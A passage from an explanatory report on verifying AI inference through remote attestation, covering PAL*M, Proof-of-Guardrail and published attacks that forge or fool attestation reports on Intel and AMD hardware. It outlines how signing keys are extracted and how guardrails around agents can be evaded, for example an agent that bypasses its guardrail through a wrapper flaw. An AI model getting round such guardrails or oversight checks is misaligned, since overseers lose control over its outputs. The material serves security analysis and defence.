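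The scheme depends heavily on who controls the key server. If it belongs to the cloud company that hosts the model, that company could use it to decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that if a developer retires a version of the loader because of a security flaw but the key server still accepts it, an attacker can run that version to obtain the weights.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes exploratory work with Tinfoil in which the model's owner verifies the machine before releasing the decryption key, and the user verifies it before sending any data.

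### Settings outside the measurement

Even if the report covers both the software and the weights, parts of the configuration can change without changing the report:

- Text or settings that arrive with a request. A company between the customer and the measured machine could add its own system prompt, for instance, if it can read the request.
- Settings that the software fetches over the network after it starts.
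- Adapters that the inference server loads while running, unless they come from a verified disk.
- Writable storage. Tinfoil lets customers attach encrypted disks that the report doesn't cover, and somebody who controls the host could restore an older copy of one.
- Services that the software calls, such as a search tool or another company's model.

A provider can include some of these in the measurement by fixing them in advance, as Bicakci does with the prompt template. But every edit to the system prompt then produces a new measurement that customers have to approve.

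### PAL\*M: a report on one answer

The designs so far show that an answer came from a machine set up to run a certain model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reports on a particular operation, such as answering a prompt or fine-tuning a model. For a single answer, software inside a confidential virtual machine hashes the prompt, the model, the tokenizer and the response. It puts these hashes into the processor's report, along with the verifier's challenge and evidence about the GPU. The report then supports the claim that this model produced this response to this prompt.

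They built the system with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 and compared it with the same machine without the extra hashing:

| Model | One prompt | 50-prompt session |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s → 43.3 s | 227.0 s → 256.2 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 s → 40.6 s | 471.2 s → 489.7 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 s → 29.9 s | 232.7 s → 249.4 s |

The paper reports the overhead for Llama as a share of total time, 66% for one prompt and 11% for a session. Compared with the time without hashing, one prompt took about three times as long and a session took 13% longer.

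Hashing the model took nearly all the extra time, but it has to happen only once per session. The 15-gigabyte Llama model took about 27 seconds to hash. At that speed, the 140-gigabyte model would take over four minutes, so a provider would want to run many prompts in each session.

*PAL\*M* can also produce evidence about training, which outsiders usually can't check by repeating the run. Training programs often read records from a disk in random order, and an ordinary hash would depend on that order. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore turn each record into a number, multiply the numbers together, and keep the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Suppose three records become 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. Multiplied in any order, the numbers give 105, which leaves a remainder of 6. *PAL\*M* hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, so an attacker can't swap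 two records unnoticed.

With this method, training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took 425 minutes instead of 401. Fine-tuning the three larger models took 1% to 2% longer. A developer could combine a report on fine-tuning with a report on an answer to show that the answer came from a model fine-tuned on a particular dataset. The verifier would still need a trusted source for the hashes of that dataset and the original model.

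The researchers checked a formal model of the protocol with a program called Tamarin, which confirmed the security properties they had specified. That check doesn't rule out mistakes in the code. They assumed that the GPU and virtual machine were securely paired, so the model doesn't cover an attacker who reassigns the GPU. They also excluded physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side channels such as timing or power use.

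### Proof that a guardrail ran

Some users care more about whether a safety check is on than about which model is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is about developers who advertise a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's messages or actions, but may not use it.

The guardrail is open source and runs inside a TEE as part of a wrapper program. The hardware measures the wrapper when it starts. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, passes its messages through the guardrail, and requests a report that contains a hash of the user's message and the response. The user can verify that the guardrail ran, without learning how the agent works.

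Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should with any working hash and signature. The test shows the basic checks work, but it gives little evidence about more sophisticated attacks.

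Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and agent 25% to 38% slower. Each report took about 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify. An ordinary machine that could run the agent cost $0.0104 per hour. The TEE machine cost $0.192 per hour, mainly because the enclave needs much more memory.

A report that the guardrail ran doesn't mean it worked. One guardrail used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and detected only 54% of the unsafe examples. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent that gets harmful text past it. If the wrapper has a flaw that lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent might bypass the guardrail completely. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to supply only prompts, not executable code, and say nobody should advertise the system as proof of safety.

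The report also doesn't identify the models. In the experiments, both the agent's model and Llama Guard 3 ran on outside services, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter. The measured code shows which service the wrapper called and which model it requested. A user who wants to know which weights classified the message has to trust OpenRouter and the provider behind it.

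## How can remote attestation be forged or misread?

Encrypting each prompt for the machine in the report protects a customer if the provider sends another machine's report. But the customer must still trust the chip to keep its signing key secret, because a provider that extracts the key can write any report and sign it correctly. The customer must also trust their own software to check the whole report, since even a genuine report can mislead a client that checks only the signature.

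Forgery used to look expensive. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment needed to watch a server's memory. In 2025 and 2026 researchers published attacks that cost far less:

| Attack | Access needed | Hardware | What a verifier would wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Reports on programs that run without protection |
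| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief physical access | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Reports on software that the attacker can alter |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX with DDR5 memory; AMD SEV-SNP in part | Any Intel report the attacker cares to write |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | Administrative control of the server and its firmware | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan processors | Any report in that chip's name, for any firmware version |

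DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

### Watching encrypted memory

The memory chips sit outside the processor, so the processor encrypts protected data before sending it to them. Intel's and AMD's server processors do this deterministically, which means that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Suppose a program writes three numbers to one address, one after another:

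```
written     visible outside the processor
7           c19e
3           08d4
7           c19e
```

An observer who can't decrypt `c19e` can still see that the first and third numbers are equal. If they also know that the program has just written a 7, they learn that `c19e` stands for 7 at that address. With enough such matches, they can build a dictionary and use it to read secrets.

Intel's earlier chips for personal computers used a stronger method, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues say Intel changed the method because it wanted to encrypt up to a terabyte.

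WireTap and TEE.fail both use an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker record the data passing between them. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap's interposer costs under $1,000. WireTap's inventors, at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the key that signs SGX reports. They wrote in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that this lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

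The researchers tried the key on several blockchain networks that admit any computer with a valid report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs, describes how they extracted the key in under 45 minutes, then used a forged report to join the test version of one network, Secret. The network sent them a secret seed meant only for protected machines.

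TEE.fail applied the same approach to DDR5 memory and TDX. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6. The equipment again cost under $1,000, and Chuang and colleagues say the attack is within reach of hobbyists.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a TDX server's Intel-certified key, on which every report's signature depends. The server had every available update and Intel's highest status, "UpToDate", so a verifier that required fully patched hardware would have accepted it.

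### What a provider could do with the key

Suppose the provider in the running example extracts the certified key from one TDX server. It can then sign reports on any computer, including ordinary servers that run the 8-bit model. It fills in each report with the launch measurement of the promised software, the customer's nonce and a hash of the ordinary server's public key. Every check described so far passes, including the check on the weights, because the customer relies on the launch measurement to show that the machine enforces the weights' root hash.

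Checking the GPU's report doesn't reveal that the processor's report is forged. Only measured software links the two reports, and someone who can forge the processor's report doesn't have to run that software. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and their interface to a language model passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

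The results for AMD were narrower. On Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys used by OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. They didn't extract the key that signs AMD's reports, but a provider might not need it. If the method also worked on the private key tied to server A's genuine report, server B could use that key to answer in A's place.

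### Battering RAM

Battering RAM's interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with colleagues in Birmingham. It changes memory traffic instead of just recording it. The researchers said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025) that the device behaves normally while the server starts and passes all the startup checks. It later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted memory or restore old contents.

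On SGX, this gave the researchers plaintext access to protected memory. On AMD's chips, it broke attestation even with every patch installed. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs only brief physical access to the machine. The researchers suggest that a rogue cloud employee, the police, or someone who tampers with memory modules before delivery could carry out the attack. The interposer works only with DDR4, though they think a more advanced one could work with DDR5.

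### Why old firmware can't sign as new firmware

The fourth attack in the table defeats a protection that AMD added because of an earlier failure. AMD's first chips for encrypted virtual machines signed every report with one permanent key, and the firmware version was only a field in the report. An operator could reinstall old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to extract the key, and sign reports that falsely listed the newest version.

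SEV-SNP chips therefore use a different key for each firmware version. Each chip contains a secret value called the root seed. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly and gives the firmware only the result, with more rounds of hashing for older firmware. Here is a simplified version with five firmware versions and a toy hash that squares a number and keeps the last three digits:

```
version 4 (highest)    347    the root seed
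version 3              409    347² = 120,409
version 2              281    409² = 167,281
version 1              961    281² =  78,961
version 0              521    961² = 923,521
```

Version 1 of the firmware receives the number 961 and derives its signing key from it. It can hash 961 to get 521, version 0's number, and so sign as version 0, which AMD allows on purpose. To sign as version 2, it would need the number that hashes to 961, which is impractical to find with a real hash. AMD certifies each version's key separately, so a verifier that requires version 3 will reject anything signed with version 1's key.

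Real chips number their versions from 0 to 255 and repeat the process for three layers of software. The protection depends completely on keeping the root seed secret, because anyone who has it (347 in this example) can calculate every other number in the list.

### The root seed of EPYC Milan

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. Other researchers had done this in 2021 by disturbing the chip's power supply, which generally requires opening the server. Shen and Qin used only software, but they needed administrative control of the server and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which an operator normally has.

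The first stage, MilanLaunchy, reinstalls old firmware with a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. The flaw lets the attacker run their own code on the AMD Secure Processor, the separate processor that signs reports. To guard against such a rollback, AMD raised the firmware's version number when it fixed the flaw, so the hijacked firmware receives only the seed for the lowest version. In the toy example, the attacker would get only 521.

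The second stage, BadFuse, gets around that. The root seed is stored in fuses, which are parts of the chip that can be set only once. The chip stops later software from reading these fuses but not from writing to them, and Shen and Qin used this gap to recover the seed. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not released. If a verifier required the latest security patches, a forged report could list them.

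Shen and Qin limit their claim to Milan. AMD's later generations check the firmware again after decrypting it, which blocks the first stage. They don't establish whether the fuses in those later chips have the same weakness.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a bulletin of 12 May, calls the first stage a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021. It doesn't mention BadFuse, which Shen and Qin had reported on 8 April. They quote AMD's reply of 29 April, which said that an internal specialist believed no action was necessary because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

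This answer is hard to accept when the operator is the suspect. The first code that a Milan chip runs is permanent, and it doesn't prevent an operator from going back to the old firmware. AMD's 2021 fix still allowed the downgrade but made it useless for forging newer reports, and BadFuse removes that protection. A customer who doesn't trust the operator should probably refuse all reports from Milan chips, since no later firmware version can prove that the seed is still secret.

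### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both responded to the interposer attacks by saying that their products were never meant to resist them. Intel cites a 2021 publication in which it said that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against an attacker with physical access. It declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations against TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

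Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, agrees that the attacks need physical access but rejects this as a defence: "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." KU Leuven likewise describes the technology as designed to shield data even from the cloud provider.

As Intel and AMD say, they disclosed in advance that they exclude physical attacks. But whether that exclusion matters to a customer depends on who houses the server. If the provider rents confidential virtual machines from Google, it would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks, or bribe someone who can, to attach an interposer. The customer then has to trust Google's physical security, which many customers would accept.

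If the provider owns the building, the exclusion covers the party that the customer wants to check. An employee can open the server during working hours, and the equipment costs little compared with a server that can run a 70-billion-parameter model.

Renting from Google doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a standard report doesn't show where the machine is. The provider could buy one second-hand TDX server, extract its key, and sign reports for machines anywhere. The Ritual employee points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can run the same firmware at home and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

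The manufacturers' exclusion doesn't apply to the Milan attack, which needs only software. SEV-SNP is supposed to resist an operator with full administrative control.

### Proving where a machine is

One defense against extracted keys is to accept reports only from particular processors. Each Intel report identifies the processor, so a customer can list the machines they believe are in a safe place and reject reports signed with a key from any other machine. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists or checks on location. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

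Somebody still has to establish which machines belong on the list. In some clouds, the company that owns the building signs a statement that the machine is there. The post compares what was available, apparently in the first half of 2026:

| Service | Who vouches for the machine's location |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft, through a separate certificate |
| Amazon Nitro | Amazon, in the report itself |
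| Google, ordinary confidential virtual machines | Nobody |
| Google Confidential Space (containers only) | Google, in a signed token |
| OVH and OpenMetal | Nobody |
| Phala Cloud | Human witnesses, at an early stage |

Google was reportedly working on a way to link attestation reports to its own machines. Unlike Intel's and AMD's technologies, Amazon's Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, and its customers rely on Amazon for everything.

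Intel has published a specification, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that gives any owner a standard way to sign a processor's identifier. It would let smaller hosting companies vouch for their machines as the large clouds do. At the time of the post, the tools to use it did not exist, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

An owner's endorsement is useful if the customer trusts the owner. In the running example, it works if the provider rents from a company that signs for its own data centre. If the provider owns the data centre, its endorsement is just another promise from the party being checked.

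A project called Proof of Cloud tries to avoid relying on the owner by having people visit the data centre and confirm that a particular machine is there. Each processor needs its own check, so the method would be slow for a large fleet. The project had also designed two further levels, one using cryptography and the other continuous monitoring, but had deployed neither. A visit only shows where the machine was that day, so an owner who controls the building could attach an interposer later.

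### Revoking keys and changing the hardware

If a chip's key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate, and verifiers that check for revocation will then reject its reports. This works only if somebody discovers the leak. A provider that extracted a key to cheat its customers would have no reason to publish it, and reports signed with it would look normal. With Intel's endorsement scheme, an owner could also reset a machine, which would give it a new identifier and invalidate its old endorsements. Resetting helps an owner recover after a break-in, but it doesn't protect customers from a dishonest owner, who wouldn't reset the machine.

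Better memory encryption would address the cause. Some newer Xeon processors have an optional mode that detects altered memory, and Intel recommends it as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode doesn't stop an attacker who only reads memory, as in TEE.fail. AMD's newest chips hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but Chuang and colleagues bypassed this by reading it directly from the wires.

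To stop these attacks, a chip would have to encrypt the same data differently each time. Intel has indicated that it can't add this to existing processors with an update, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. Chuang and colleagues consider how to do it for large memories an open research problem. The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to build open hardware that resists physical attack, and one component alone is planned as a four-year programme.

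A customer who cares about which model is running, but not about secrecy, can also buy the same service from several unrelated operators and compare the answers. One honest operator is enough to reveal a difference. For language models, the comparison has to be statistical.

### A valid signature on a bad report

Nobody has to steal a key to deceive a client that checks too little. Suppose the customer's software receives this report:

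```
                      in the report    expected
signature             valid            valid
nonce                 5d20...          b81f...
launch measurement    77ab...          e41c...
debugging allowed     yes              no
firmware version      5                8 or later
key hash              c3f8...          9a07...
```

An attestation report can have a genuine signature and still fail every other check. A client that checked only the signature would show the customer a green tick, even though the machine could be running any software, with debugging on.

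In TEE.fail, researchers filled a forged TDX report with meaningless measurements, and it still verified as "UpToDate". That status describes the hardware and its patches, so the client has to compare the measurements with expected values separately. A programmer who takes "UpToDate" to mean "running the right software" may skip that step. The post describes several blockchain projects that verify Intel reports through a shared service and add their own lists of accepted programs.

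If a client forgets to compare the nonce, the provider can send an old report that it saved before changing the software. The risk is smaller if the client still checks the key, because the private key should have disappeared when the old virtual machine shut down. But a provider that had extracted that key could keep using the old report.

The worst case is a client that doesn't check attestation reports at all. The provider may offer reports to anyone who asks, while most customers connect with an ordinary web library that never requests one. A client can also skip the check without warning if, for example, a developer has set it to continue when the verification service is unreachable, so that an outage doesn't interrupt customers. The provider could then avoid the check by blocking that service. If the provider also supplies the client, someone independent needs to read its code and check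 later updates.

### Code that the measurement doesn't cover

A client can compare every field correctly and still miss software that the measurement doesn't cover. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and can contain small programs for the kernel to run. Shen and Qin cite a 2025 attack, BadAML, in which a malicious host used these tables to insert code into the kernel of a confidential virtual machine. The launch measurement didn't include the tables, so the attack didn't change it.

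In the running example, the provider could start exactly the promised image and still add code through the tables. Intel's TDX can record the tables in one of its extra registers, but this helps only if the verifier knows what value to expect. The Ritual employee reports that Google published no signed reference values for the tables. Shen and Qin suggest stronger isolation inside the virtual machine as a fundamental remedy.

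On Azure, the launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software that runs beneath the customer's operating system. This layer manages a virtual TPM, which holds the measurements of the customer's own software. A customer who checks only the launch measurement therefore confirms which Microsoft layer is running but learns nothing about the inference server.

Chutes warns that a service can have a valid processor report while its GPU is outside the protected area. The host could then read the model weights and the customer's data in GPU memory. Chutes sells confidential computing on GPUs, so it has a commercial interest in this warning, but the warning is sound.

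### Accepting outdated firmware

A verifier should require firmware that is recent enough to include the important fixes, but a version number doesn't always show whether a fix is present. AMD signals fixes in different ways:

- For a flaw in how its processors accept microcode (low-level updates to the processor itself), AMD changed the attestation report so that a virtual machine can confirm the fix.
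- AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* concerns a flaw that lets an administrator redirect memory traffic on some Zen 5 products. The bulletin's list of fixes includes version values for verifiers to check.
- AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists a separate bit of platform information that indicates the fix. On Milan, the update left the bootloader's version number unchanged.

In the last case, a verifier that checked only the bootloader's version couldn't distinguish a patched Milan server from an unpatched one. Whoever maintains the policy has to read each bulletin and add the right condition, and customers are unlikely to do this themselves.

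The provider may ask customers to accept the old version while it updates its servers, and that exception can easily become permanent. A customer is safer granting an exception with an end date than lowering the minimum version.

### Expected values from the party under test

Comparing measurements does not protect a client if the provider controls both the image and the expected value. Suppose the provider's website publishes `e41c...` as the expected launch measurement. The provider then builds an image that runs the 8-bit model, gets `77ab...`, and updates the website. A client that fetches the expected value from that page will accept the new image, and the attestation will be genuine.

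Google's firmware shows a milder version of the problem. Google signs the expected measurements for the firmware in its confidential virtual machines, so a customer can confirm that they have the intended binary. But Google hasn't published the source code, and outsiders can't reproduce the build. If the customer wants to check Google itself, a matching measurement shows only that Google is running the firmware it chose.

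The Ritual employee similarly concludes that customers of all three large clouds still have to trust the operator. The employee also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google until 2025 and thinks removing the host from the set of trusted parties is a bad goal. She values confidential computing because it makes forcing a cloud company to hand over customers' data too expensive. That is a much weaker promise than protection against a dishonest operator, and it gives little evidence of whether the operator is running the right model.
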